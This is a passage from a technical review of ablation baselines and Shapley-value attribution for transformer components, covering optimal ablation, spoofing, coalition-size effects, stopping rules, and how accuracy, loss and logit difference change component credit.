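There is no general formula for $a_i^*$, so Li and Janson start at the component's mean and use gradient descent. At each step, they run the ablated network on a small batch of inputs, calculate how the loss changes with each number in the constant, and move the constant slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For an attention head, they optimize the 64 numbers before the output projection instead of the 768 after it, so the constant cannot add anything to the residual stream that the head could not.

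Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, gives a cheaper approximation for a component that outputs a single number, $A(x)$. It treats the loss on each input as a parabola around the component's real output. With Li and Janson's loss, the lowest point of each parabola is at the real output, where the prediction doesn't change. The best constant is then a weighted average:

$$a^* \approx \frac{\sum_x h_x\,A(x)}{\sum_x h_x}$$

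The weight $h_x$ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss on input $x$ rises as the output moves away from its real value. If the curvature is the same on every input, the formula gives the mean output. Suppose a component outputs 0 on three inputs and 4 on a fourth, so its mean output is 1. If the curvature is three times as high on the fourth input as on the others, the formula gives 12/6 = 2.

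Either method can miss the best constant. For component D, the curvature is the same at +1 and −1, so the formula gives 0. Gradient descent that starts at exactly 0 also stays there, because a tiny change in D has almost no effect on $D^2$. In practice, an average over a finite sample is rarely exactly 0, so gradient descent that starts from that average would probably move away from 0.

### Deletion and spoofing

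Suppose, as a simplification, that the output of one head identifies the name that occurs twice in an IOI sentence, and later heads copy the other name. In the sentence where Mary gives John the apple, the head's output stands for "Mary". Replacing it can do damage in several ways:

- Deletion: the replacement stands for no name. Later heads can't distinguish the two names, and the model gives each the same probability.
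- Spoofing with another input's information: the replacement stands for "John", so the model confidently answers "Mary".
- Spoofing with contradictory information: the replacement stands for "Alice", who isn't in the sentence. Later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training, and their response could be almost anything.

Every total ablation deletes all the information a component's output carries about the current input. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond the optimal loss gap to spoofing. For the median component on IOI, the optimal gap was a third of the gap under mean ablation, so by this reasoning most of the damage from mean ablation came from spoofing.

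This stretches the meaning of "spoofing". In an earlier example, head K always writes 2, and a later neuron needs that 2 to respond to head Q. Optimal ablation sets K to 2 and does no damage, so all the damage from zero-ablating K would count as spoofing. But zeroing K does damage by removing a constant that the model needs, not by misleading the model about the input. The extra damage is better described as avoidable, whether or not the replacement value misleads the model.

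Optimal ablation can't always avoid spoofing either. If later layers respond only to whether a component's output is positive or negative, every nonzero constant pushes the model toward one answer. Li and Janson acknowledge that a component may have no value that works as a compromise between inputs.

### Why no total ablation has a smaller loss gap

Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when component $i$ always outputs $a$. A total ablation replaces the component's output with some $A$, possibly random, that is independent of the input $x$. Because of this independence, the inputs have the same distribution whatever value $A$ takes, so the expected loss for that value is $g(A)$. Averaging over the values of $A$ gives

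$$\mathbb{E}_{x,A}\Big[L\big(M_i(x,A),\,M(x)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_A\big[g(A)\big] \;\ge\; g(a_i^*)$$

The inequality holds because an average can't be lower than the minimum. The proof covers resample ablation, where $A$ is random, and zero and mean ablation, where $A$ always has the same value.

It doesn't cover partial ablations, whose replacements may carry useful information about the input. In one test on the Greater-Than task, the circuit optimized for counterfactual ablation had a loss of 0.021, while the one optimized for optimal ablation had a loss of 0.029. Li and Janson had trained the constants only briefly.

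The guarantee also applies only to the loss that the constant minimizes. A constant chosen for KL divergence may lower accuracy or the logit difference more than the mean does. The same proof would work for another averaged loss if the researcher optimized the constant again, but a best constant may not exist. For example, suppose the researcher compares the $E \times D^2$ model with the correct answers instead of the intact model's predictions. The intact model has a logit difference of 1 and a loss of 0.31. Setting D to 3 raises the logit difference to 9 and cuts the loss to 0.0001, and larger values of D keep lowering the loss. Using the intact model's predictions as the target avoids this problem, because no ablated model can match them better than the intact model does.

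### Results for circuits

Li and Janson tested the method by searching for circuits in GPT-2 small. They divided the model into 32,491 edges, each connecting one component's output to another component's input, and looked for small sets of edges that could reproduce the model's predictions with all the others ablated. They ran a separate search for each ablation rule.

With 1,000 edges on IOI, about 3% of the total, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The proof doesn't quite guarantee the last two results, because for circuits the optimized constant was the same at every position after the start, while mean ablation could use a different average at each early position.

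Li and Janson also compared these circuits with the one Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the manual circuit's. Under the other rules, the search found circuits with fewer edges and losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuit probably contains the important components, so rules that make it look poor must be adding damage through spoofing. This is plausible, but the gap may also be smaller under optimal ablation because the optimized constants compensate for parts the manual circuit lacks.

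### The best constants depend on the coalition

Li and Janson note that Shapley values are as compatible with optimal ablation as with any other ablation rule, but they don't compute any Shapley values. Combining the two raises a problem that zero and mean ablation don't have, because the best constant for one component can depend on which others are missing.

In the earlier model, heads P and Q both write +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, so the logit difference, $P \times Q$, is 1 on every input. If only P is missing, its best constant is 0, because any other value makes the logit difference negative on half the inputs. If both heads are missing, setting both to 1 reproduces the intact model's output exactly. A researcher can optimize the constants separately for every coalition, or optimize each head's constant once, with only that head missing, and reuse it whenever that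 head is missing.

| Heads working | Best constants for the missing heads | Logit difference, constants optimized again | Logit difference, constants fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | P = 1, Q = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P | Q = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | P = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P, Q | none needed | 1 | 1 |

Each head has a Shapley value of 0 in the game with new constants and 0.5 in the game with fixed ones.

Optimizing the constants again for each $S$ preserves the guarantee, because the proof also works when the outputs of all the missing components are treated as a single vector. Each $v(S)$ is then the best the model can do when only the members of $S$ respond to the input. If the metric is the loss with its sign reversed, the total to divide is the smallest that any total ablation can give. An individual component's share can still be larger than under another ablation rule. In the $E \times D^2$ model,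 mean ablation divides the credit equally between D and E, while optimal ablation gives it all to E.

However, a component's marginal contribution no longer measures only the effect of restoring that component. When P joins the empty coalition, Q's constant also changes from 1 to 0, and the logit difference falls by 1.

Fixed constants make each marginal contribution easier to interpret because only one component changes at a time, but they no longer provide the guarantee. With both heads missing, constants of 0 give a logit difference of 0, while resampling both heads from the same input gives 1, a perfect match.

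Using fixed constants also takes far less computation than refitting them for each coalition. Sampling 100 orders of GPT-2 small's 144 heads produces about 14,300 coalitions, and with fixed constants each one needs only a measurement. Li and Janson used 10,000 training batches to fit the constants for a single circuit, so fitting them for every coalition at that length would take about 143 million batches. Starting each fit from the constants of the previous coalition in the order would probably reduce that number.

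Sampling fewer coalitions also saves computation. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) stops sampling a neuron once its estimate is precise enough to place it inside or outside the top $k$. Each remaining coalition would still need its own constants.

A compromise is to train one set of constants on many random coalitions. The circuit search does something similar by training the constants while it ablates random edges. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses the same procedure to prune transformers before translating them into readable programs. Both papers update a constant only when it fully replaces the component's output, because the search also mixes the two, and the best constant for a mixture may differ from the best one for full replacement.

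For a Shapley game, the random coalitions should have the same weights as in the Shapley formula. In the model with heads P and Q, this gives a constant of about 0.67 for each head and a Shapley value of about 0.28, between the results of the other two games. The constants then have the lowest average loss of any single set, but the guarantee doesn't hold for any particular coalition.

### Constants that help the model too much

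Optimal ablation may hide a component's importance if the constant causes the model to use a mechanism that it normally doesn't. In an earlier example, a primary component outputs a cue, and a backup outputs the cue only if the primary component outputs 0. Optimal ablation sets the primary component to 0, so the backup outputs the cue and the loss gap is 0, even though only the primary component outputs the cue in the intact model. Zero ablation would have the same effect by chance, but optimal ablation searches for values that keep the loss low.

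Li and Janson raise this objection and reply that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the duplication would waste capacity. This reply isn't very convincing for IOI, because GPT-2 small has backup name movers.

Their experiment with random circuits is a better reply. With one constant for each of GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers, the optimization can adjust about 18,400 numbers. If adjusting that many numbers were enough to produce the behaviour from unrelated parts, random circuits would do well too. On IOI, random circuits of 400 to 500 edges had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for an optimized circuit. They trained the constants on only 200 batches, but a smaller check suggested that more training would not help the random circuits much.

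This is good evidence that constants can't make arbitrary components perform the task. But a constant could still activate a backup for one missing component. Shapley values partly correct for that, because they include coalitions in which the backup is missing too. In the example, the primary component and the backup each get half the credit.

### Baselines designed for other goals

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposes peak ablation, which also replaces the outputs of components with constants, but chooses the most common value instead of the one with the lowest loss. The components are the individual numbers that a head produces before its output projection. For each number, peak ablation sorts the recorded values into narrow bins and uses the middle of the fullest bin. The paper suggests that each component has a default value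 when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that other constants add noise to the residual stream.

How well each constant preserves accuracy depends on the model. Ablating a random half of these components in the language model Mistral 7B reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. With 90% ablated in RoBERTa, accuracy was 11.2% with zeros and 6.4% with peak values. The differences between the three constants were not significant in a vision transformer. Most of the components have values centred near zero, so the constants are often similar.

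A component's most common output isn't always neutral. If a component outputs +1 on 51% of inputs and −1 on the rest, its most common output is +1, which is misleading for the other 49%.

Ren and colleagues designed their method for input features. They choose the baselines that explain the model with the fewest joint effects. In their example of $w(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$, with $x_p=3$ and $x_q=4$, baselines of 2 and 3 make both factors zero and leave a single effect, $w$ from the pair. Baselines of 1 and 1 split the same output into four effects: $2w$ with neither input, $-4w$ from $x_p$, $-3w$ from $x_q$ and $6w$ from the pair. The time needed to list every effect grows exponentially with the number of features, so they train the baselines to minimize the average effect of adding a feature to small coalitions.

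The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a Shapley value. One of the paper's test functions contains the term $-1.98\,x_6(x_4-0.94)$, with both inputs equal to 1. The learned baselines give $x_6$ a Shapley value of −0.06, while baselines of zero give it 0.87. On a set of simple functions, the learned baselines gave the correct Shapley value for every input, while baselines of zero did so for 83% of inputs. But the correct values came from the same principle of using the fewest effects, so this result shows that the training works but doesn't show that the principle is right.

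Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, also work with input features. They choose a baseline where the model's output is neutral, meaning exactly at the decision threshold. If a bank approves loans when a model's output is above 0.5 and an applicant scores 0.8, the Shapley values sum to 0.3, the margin by which the applicant passed.

Many combinations of inputs can produce a neutral output. For a model with a single layer, Izzo and colleagues narrow them down by setting every feature with a positive weight to the same percentile $p$ and every feature with a negative weight to the percentile $1-p$. Suppose the score is income minus debt minus 2, the threshold is 0, and both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Then $10p - 10(1-p) - 2 = 0$, so $p$ is 0.6 and the baseline is an income of 6 and a debt of 4.

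With more layers, they repeat the search backwards from the output, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. In their experiments, only this baseline made the model's confidence fall steadily to zero as they removed features, which is largely what they designed it to do. When they retrained the model without its highest-ranked features, the neutral baseline did best on credit-card data, but random draws from the data did best on synthetic data.

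A neutral baseline for components would be a set of constants with which the fully ablated network scores the answers equally. In the three-component model, zero and mean ablation both meet this condition but rank the components differently.

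## What happens when many components are removed at once

The Shapley value of an attention head in GPT-2 small gives equal weight to 144 coalition sizes. Removing one head from the otherwise intact model tests only one of those sizes, which carries 0.7% of the weight. Half the weight falls on networks missing at least 72 of the other heads, and only about 10% on networks missing fewer than 15.

Two baselines can have similar effects when a few heads are removed, but that is little evidence of how they affect a network with 500 heads missing. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablating the five of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads that matter most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of problems.

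Some differences between components may also appear only when many are removed. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studies a reasoning model with 1,920 attention heads, comparing "receiver" heads, which concentrate their attention on particular earlier sentences, with a random selection of other heads. Ablating 128 heads of either kind did not significantly change the model's 64.1% accuracy on mathematics problems, and ablating 256 lowered it only slightly. Ablating 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy to 28%, compared with 37% for the same number of other heads.

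### Which coalitions supply the credit

Let $\bar v(k)$ be the average value of all coalitions with $k$ working components. In a random order, the component that joins a coalition of size $k$ adds $\bar v(k+1)-\bar v(k)$ on average, so

$$\sum_{i}\phi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\big[\bar v(k+1)-\bar v(k)\big]$$

Each bracket is the total credit for all components at one coalition size. A researcher can estimate these totals by removing components at random and measuring how performance falls.

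Pochinkov and colleagues did this for the individual numbers that attention heads produce before the output projection. The table gives Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token. In the last two columns, the replacements come from running the model on random tokens and on text that another language model generated.

| Share ablated | Mean | Zero | Random tokens | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
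| 0% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| 50% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 26.1% | 17.9% |
| 90% | 10.8% | 9.5% | 7.4% | 4.1% |

Under mean ablation, performance falls 10 points over the first half of the removals and 39 over the next 40%. With generated text, it falls 42 points over the first half and only 14 over the next 40%. The Shapley values therefore mostly describe how components help a badly damaged network under mean ablation, and how they help a fairly complete one with generated text. Random tokens and generated text are unusual inputs, so ordinary resampling might do less damage than in the last two columns.

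Which baseline gives the higher loss can depend on the fraction of components ablated. In RoBERTa, ablating half of them gave a loss of 5.2 with means and 7.9 with random tokens. At 90%, the loss was 13.3 with means and 11.3 with random tokens.

### How the changes accumulate

A simplified calculation shows why one removal is a poor guide to a hundred. Suppose each head writes a constant vector of length 1 plus a variation whose squared length averages 1, and the variations of different heads are uncorrelated. Ignore any changes in what the remaining heads compute. If a researcher ablates $k$ heads, the expected squared change in the residual stream is

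- $k$ under mean ablation, which removes $k$ variations
- $2k$ under resample ablation, which removes $k$ variations and adds $k$ unrelated ones
- $k^2+k$ under zero ablation if all the constants point in the same direction, or $2k$ if they are perpendicular.

Ablating one head changes the residual stream by about 1.4 under zero ablation or resampling, and by 1 under mean ablation. Ablating all 144 heads changes it by 12 under mean ablation and 17 under resampling. Under zero ablation, the change ranges from 17, if the heads' constants are perpendicular, to 144.5, if they are aligned.

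Setting many components' outputs to zero also shrinks the residual stream if those outputs mostly add to its norm. Layer normalization restores the overall scale before the next block, but not each component's share of the total, so the token's own embedding makes up a larger share of what later layers receive than it did in training.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) measured the cumulative effect of zero ablation in 17 language models. The models had to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, answered 71.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Zeroing 800 random heads lowered its accuracy to below 50%. The damage also depended on which heads were removed. Zeroing the 800 heads whose attention most closely matched a profile that favours the unrepeated item lowered accuracy only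 to 63.5%.

The other baselines differ most when several components carry the same information. Suppose 16 heads each write the correct answer, $s$, and later layers read their sum. Since $s$ is +1 or −1 equally often, the intact network produces only sums of +16 and −16. The table gives the sum when $s$ is +1, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Heads ablated | Zero or mean | Separate resampling | Prompt with the opposite answer |
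|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 ± 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 ± 2.8 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 ± 3.5 | −8 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 ± 4 | −16 |

As more heads are removed, mean ablation reduces the signal to a constant. Under separate resampling, each removed head takes its output from a different input, and these outputs mostly cancel. The 16 heads always agree in the intact network, but when all of them are resampled they agree in only one of 32,768 draws on average. Under counterfactual ablation, the signals from the two prompts cancel when half the heads are removed, but once all are removed the heads agree again, as they would on a real input. The combinations least like a real input therefore occur at intermediate coalition sizes, which together have most of the Shapley weight.

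Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the point about fragments in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the outputs of two components, each a single number, fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on zero. One input gives $(r,0)$ and another gives $(0,r)$. Combining the first number from $(r,0)$ with the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41$r$ from the centre. Mixing eventually produces an unnatural combination for almost every shape except a box aligned with the axes, where any value of one component can occur with any value of the other.

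Moving activations outside their natural range doesn't always distort the result. Grant and colleagues call a deviation harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs don't. Distance from normal activations therefore signals possible error but doesn't measure it.

Replacing some components' outputs with those from a counterfactual prompt can do more damage than replacing all of them. On the IOI task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that counterfactually ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.7, compared with 3.68 for all 144 heads. Restoring the other 118 heads to the fully ablated network would therefore reduce the logit difference by about 1, a negative joint contribution to the empty coalition that a test on the intact network would not detect.

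### What remains when every component is gone

Ghorbani and Zou give the total to be divided among the components as $V(N)$, the performance of the whole network. This is correct only if the network scores zero when every component is ablated. That is nearly true for Inception-v3 but not for their gender classifier. The classifier is 98% accurate, but its test set is split 40 to 60, so always predicting one class would still score 40% or 60%.

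The baseline determines how wrong the assumption is. If the players include every filter, removing them all by zero, mean or resample ablation makes the answer statistically independent of the photograph, so its accuracy must lie between 40% and 60%. Under counterfactual ablation, the accuracy can fall outside this range because the replacement depends on the photograph.

| Baseline for all filters | Accuracy | Total to divide |
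|---|---|---|
| Zero, mean or another constant | 40% or 60% | 58 or 38 points |
| Outputs from one random photograph | about 52% | about 46 points |
| Outputs from a matched photograph with the other label | about 2% | about 96 points |

The 52% is the chance that two random photographs have the same label, $0.4^2+0.6^2$. With the matched photograph, the ablated network is almost always wrong when the intact one is right. Separate draws mix thousands of photographs, and finding the network's exact accuracy in that case would require running it.

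In a transformer, the result also depends on which parts are not players. If only the heads are players, the MLP layers still process each token separately. When every head's output is set to zero, GPT-2 predicts the next token from only the current token and its position. If the heads' outputs are instead taken from a matched prompt, the network nearly gives the answer for that prompt.

A fully ablated language model may also have accuracy below chance, because it can respond with something that isn't one of the options. Pinier and colleagues zeroed heads of Llama-3.1-70B in order of their estimated effect on the correct answer. After 125 heads, accuracy dropped below the 25% expected from guessing, and it reached zero after 800. Measuring $v(\emptyset)$ takes only one evaluation and is safer than assuming it equals zero or chance.

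### Rules that stop before the network is empty

Many researchers skip evaluating badly damaged networks because it seems wasteful if they all perform at chance. Ghorbani and Zou start with the intact network, remove filters in a random order, and give zero credit to every filter removed after performance falls below a threshold. They report the threshold as 20% accuracy for Inception-v3 and 60% for the gender classifier in one appendix, but as 10% in another. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random breaks it, so the rule avoids more than 90% of the evaluations.

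In each removal order, the credits now add up to the intact accuracy minus the accuracy at the stopping point. With a threshold of 20%, the filters of Inception-v3 share a little over 54 percentage points of accuracy instead of about 74. Nearly all of this credit comes from networks with roughly 90% of their filters working, although such networks have only 10% of the weight in a Shapley value.

Other researchers limit the number of missing components directly. Held and Yang stop removing heads once half are gone, and they acknowledge that this biases their estimates towards the nearly complete network. Fekete and Bjerva use the same rule. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* samples equally from a chosen set of coalition sizes, which matches Shapley's weights only if the set includes every size. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) treat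 each attention block and each MLP block as a player, and remove at most four neighbouring blocks at a time. The smallest of their three models, Llama 3 8B, has 64 blocks.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out near-zero contributions makes the values too high, but state that the order of the components remains accurate. A small example shows that it need not. Suppose a network scores 4 points if P or its backup B is working, and components C and D add 1 point each. The Shapley values are 2 for P and B, and 1 for C and D. Now count only coalitions in which at least two other components are working:

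- With three others working, B is present and P adds nothing.
- With two others working, P adds 4 to one of the three possible pairs (C and D), for an average of 1.33.

P and B each average 0.67 over the two sizes. C and D still have 1 each, so the ranking is reversed. If the baseline instead keeps B from taking over, as resampling did in the example of a model trained with dropout, P adds 4 to every coalition, so its value is 4 with or without the stopping rule.

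Their main finding doesn't depend on the rule. They identify three early "cornerstone" blocks in each model, and removing just one can reduce accuracy to chance. But their percentages probably do depend on the rule. In Llama 3 8B, the top three blocks account for 29% of the total. If the model is at chance whenever any of the three is missing, another block can contribute only when all three are already present, which happens in a quarter of all orders. The full game would then give the other blocks a smaller share.

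How much credit a stopping rule discards depends on how quickly the baseline breaks the network. In the Mistral measurements, stopping after half the components are removed would keep about 10 points under mean ablation and 42 with generated text. If accuracy falls further after 90% are removed, this is roughly a fifth of the total under mean ablation and 70% to 75% with generated text. Stopping at a performance threshold instead makes baselines harder to compare. Removal continues to much smaller coalitions under a gentle baseline than under a harsh one, so the two sets of values average over different networks.

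Stopping rules also matter because components can rank very differently in small and large coalitions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found even lower rank correlations between noising and denoising effects in models larger than GPT-2 small. The correlation was only 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the Greater-Than task. A rule that skips small coalitions drops the denoising effect entirely.

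Held and Yang have good reason to ignore small coalitions, since they want to remove a few harmful heads and keep the rest of the network. To compare their values with those from ordinary sampling, they pruned the lowest-ranked heads first. With 44% of the model left, their ranking gave accuracy 15.1 points higher. Some of that gain may come from better sampling rather than the stopping rule, because their method also concentrates its samples on heads whose sign is uncertain.

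An average over large coalitions still satisfies the symmetry, null-player and additivity axioms, but its values no longer add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. Stopping at a performance threshold also breaks additivity. Ghorbani and Zou illustrate additivity with hospitals that can't share patient data. Each hospital computes the components' values on its own patients, and someone adds up the results. With a threshold, each hospital may stop removing components at a different point in the same order, so the sum can differ from the values for the combined data.

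A stopping threshold makes most sense for a metric that levels off, as accuracy does near chance, but loss can keep rising. When Pochinkov and colleagues mean-ablated half of the attention outputs in Mistral, its loss rose from 1.89 to 2.43, and to 6.87 when they ablated 90%. Stopping at half would leave out about nine-tenths of the total increase.

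## Accuracy, loss or logit difference as the measured output

Changing the metric changes the value of every coalition, including that of the intact network, $v(N)$, which does not depend on the baseline.

### How the metrics respond to the same change

A network gives each possible answer $y$ a logit $z_y$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_y = e^{z_y}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Let $c$ be the correct answer and $w$ a chosen wrong one.

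- Accuracy is 1 if $z_c$ is the highest logit and 0 otherwise.
- Loss is $-\log p_c$, which enters $v$ with its sign reversed.
- Logit difference is $z_c - z_w$.

Accuracy, loss and logit difference are each averaged over the prompts. If there are only two possible answers, the logit difference, $d$, determines all three for each prompt. The probability of the correct answer is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, and the answer is right if $d$ is positive. Suppose a component adds 2 to $d$ whenever it joins a coalition.

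| Logit difference | Gain in accuracy | Gain in probability | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0 | 1.6 points | 1.98 |
| −1 to 1 | 100 points | 46 points | 1.00 |
| 4 to 6 | 0 | 1.6 points | 0.02 |

The component does the same thing in each row. Accuracy changes only when the component moves the output across the decision boundary, and probability changes mostly near the boundary. Loss improves most when the component makes a confident error less confident. If the logit difference rises as components join the coalition, the top row describes small coalitions and the bottom row large ones, so the metric determines which coalition sizes contribute most to the component's Shapley value.

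### Accuracy as a vote

Suppose the fully ablated network favours the wrong answer by 2.5 logits, and restoring three heads adds 3, 2 and 1 to the logit difference, whichever other heads are present. Measured by logit difference, their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1. Measured by accuracy, the network is right whenever it has the first head or both of the others. If the heads are restored one at a time, the head that makes the answer right gets the full credit of 1. The first head does this in four of the six possible orders and each of the others in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, with the second and third heads equal even though the second adds twice as much to the logit difference.

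Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik measured voting power this way in 1954, and a network's answer resembles a vote. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a discrete metric can hide components that contribute without crossing the threshold, or give all the credit to the one that happens to cross it. Removing any one of the three heads from the intact network leaves the answer right, so an ordinary ablation test that measures accuracy scores all three at zero. The Shapley value avoids these zeros but still distorts the heads' relative contributions.

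Averaging accuracy over prompts helps, because prompts start at different distances from the decision boundary. The gain in accuracy is then the share of prompts that a component changes from wrong to right, minus the share it changes from right to wrong. But many prompts may be so far from the boundary that a component can shift the logit difference a lot without changing the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 on the IOI task, which makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the other. A component that lowers the difference from 3.5 to 0.5 removes most of this preference but doesn't change the answer. The paper treats the logit difference as a better measure of how well an intervention works than the fraction of answers flipped.

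Accuracy also needs many inputs to measure small contributions. With the batches of 128 images that Ghorbani and Zou used, one image changes accuracy by 0.78 percentage points. Inception-v3's 74% accuracy, divided evenly among its 17,216 filters, is about 0.004 points per filter. Most filters therefore leave the measured accuracy unchanged in any one ordering, and their estimates depend on the rare cases where a filter changes whether an image is classified correctly.

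### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy cannot measure further damage once a model gets every answer wrong. Huang found that GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on 200 addition problems with numbers from 1 to 20. It scored 99.5% on copying a repeated sequence of words. When accuracy starts that high, it can show a large loss of ability but may miss a fall in confidence.

Huang therefore ranked heads by the log-probability of the correct answer. On the copying task, this log-probability averaged −0.83, or a typical probability of about 44%. Zeroing one of the five highest-ranked heads lowered it by an average of 0.41 on new examples, compared with 0.03 for random heads. A drop of 0.41 reduces the typical probability to about 29%, at which the correct word can easily remain the model's first choice.

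The floor appeared again in DistilGPT2, but the ceiling did not, because that model copied with only 90.0% accuracy. The two models are closely related, but the argument about accuracy is mostly arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the architecture.

A Shapley calculation usually includes coalitions with accuracy at the floor, even if the intact model is well above it, because small coalitions perform badly. In those coalitions, accuracy doesn't measure a component's improvement to the output if the improvement is too small to make an answer correct. If the intact network and every ablated version get all the sums wrong, every component's value is zero.

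Switching to log-probability restores a measurable signal, but that signal may not be about arithmetic. Ablating the five copying heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums, by about 0.27 on average. Since the model couldn't add in the first place, some of this drop may come from general disruption, such as a lower probability for numbers of any kind. In a larger run, Huang found no reliable evidence that the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic.

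### Loss and confident errors

Loss has no upper limit. If an ablated network gives the correct word a probability of one in a million, the loss on that prompt is 13.8, about the same as the total loss on 20 prompts where the probability is one half. A few such prompts can dominate a component's average credit. Baselines that push the network towards another answer, such as resampling, produce more of these high-loss prompts.

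Loss also flattens out when the model is right, which Heimersheim and Nanda call saturation. Once the correct answer is the model's first choice, its log-probability can rise only a little further, even if the logit difference keeps growing. A component added to a network already confident in the correct answer therefore receives almost no credit.

Unlike the logit difference, loss depends on every possible answer. A head that makes all names more likely in an IOI sentence, or suppresses an unrelated word, reduces the loss without helping to choose between the two names. Whether such heads deserve credit depends on whether the question is how the model predicts the next word or how it picks the right name.

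### Logit difference and its two answers

The final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, and the logits are a linear function of it apart from layer normalization. The components' direct contributions to the logit difference therefore add up. If components also didn't affect one another, each one's direct contribution would be its Shapley value. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this additivity makes the logit difference a natural unit for transformers. Regardless of what the other components do, a head can easily add 1 to the logit difference but cannot easily add 20 percentage points to a probability.

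Logit difference leaves out every answer except the two being compared. Suppose the logits are 5 for "John", 2 for "Mary" and 9 for "the". The logit difference between the names is 3, but the model's top prediction is "the", and "John" has a probability of only 1.8%. Under this metric, a component gets no credit for making the model predict a name rather than some other word.

The logit difference can also rise because the wrong answer's logit falls. Suppose a counterfactual baseline leaves the logit difference at −4, favouring the wrong name. A component that scrambles the residual stream, making both names equally likely, raises it to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately to catch this. Denoising alone would show only the gain, but the same component would lower the logit difference in a nearly intact network, so the two effects may partly cancel in a Shapley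 value.

### The three-component model rescored

In the three-component model, mean and resample ablation give the same Shapley values when the output is logit difference (0 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C), but different values when it is accuracy or loss. The table gives the values for A, B and C in that order, with a tie between the answers counted as half right.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Reduction in loss |
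|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/12, 1/12, 1/3 | 0.147, 0.147, 0.391 |
| Mean | 0, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0.382, 0.304 |
| Resample | 0, 1/2, 0 | 0, 1.5, 1.0 |

Under zero ablation, the model is tied if no component is working, or if only A or only B is. Every other coalition gets the answer right. A therefore raises accuracy only when it joins B alone:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac13\big(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\big) + \tfrac16\big(1-\tfrac12\big) + \tfrac16(1-1) + \tfrac13(1-1) = \tfrac1{12}$$

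B's value is the same by symmetry. The total to divide is 1/2, so C gets the remaining 1/3. By accuracy, C has four times the credit of A or B, although by logit difference it has only a third more. This is because the joint effect of A and B often comes when C has already made the answer right, and a larger margin doesn't raise accuracy.

For loss under mean ablation, A changes nothing, so B joins either before or after C. If it joins before, the logit difference goes from 0 to 3 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.049. If it joins after, the logit difference goes from 2 to 5 and the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.007. B's value is the average of the two reductions:

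$$\phi_B = \tfrac12(0.645) + \tfrac12(0.120) = 0.382$$

The same calculation gives C a Shapley value of 0.304. B adds 3 to the logit difference whether it joins before or after C, but more than five-sixths of its Shapley value comes from the ordering in which it joins first.

The two baselines disagree because resampling produces a range of logit differences where mean ablation produces only one. As calculated earlier, when only B is ablated, the model is always right under mean ablation but only half the time under resampling. With everything resampled, it is also right half the time, so restoring C alone adds no accuracy. When only C is resampled, the logit differences are 5 and 1, which both give the right answer, so restoring C can't improve accuracy. Under resampling, B therefore gets all the credit for accuracy and C gets none.

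When the metric is loss, mean ablation and resampling differ most on the fully ablated model. Under mean ablation, the model gives both answers equal probability, for a loss of 0.693. Under resampling, it gives high probability to the right answer in half the draws and to the wrong answer in the other half, for an average loss of 2.507. The total that the Shapley values divide among the components therefore rises from 0.686 to 2.5, almost entirely because of the draws where the model gives the wrong answer high probability.

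### Probability and components that hurt the model

Probability also has a floor, which can hide components with negative effects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared probability with the logit difference by restoring one clean output at a time in a corrupted run. GPT-2 small has two negative name mover heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that lower the correct name's score on IOI.

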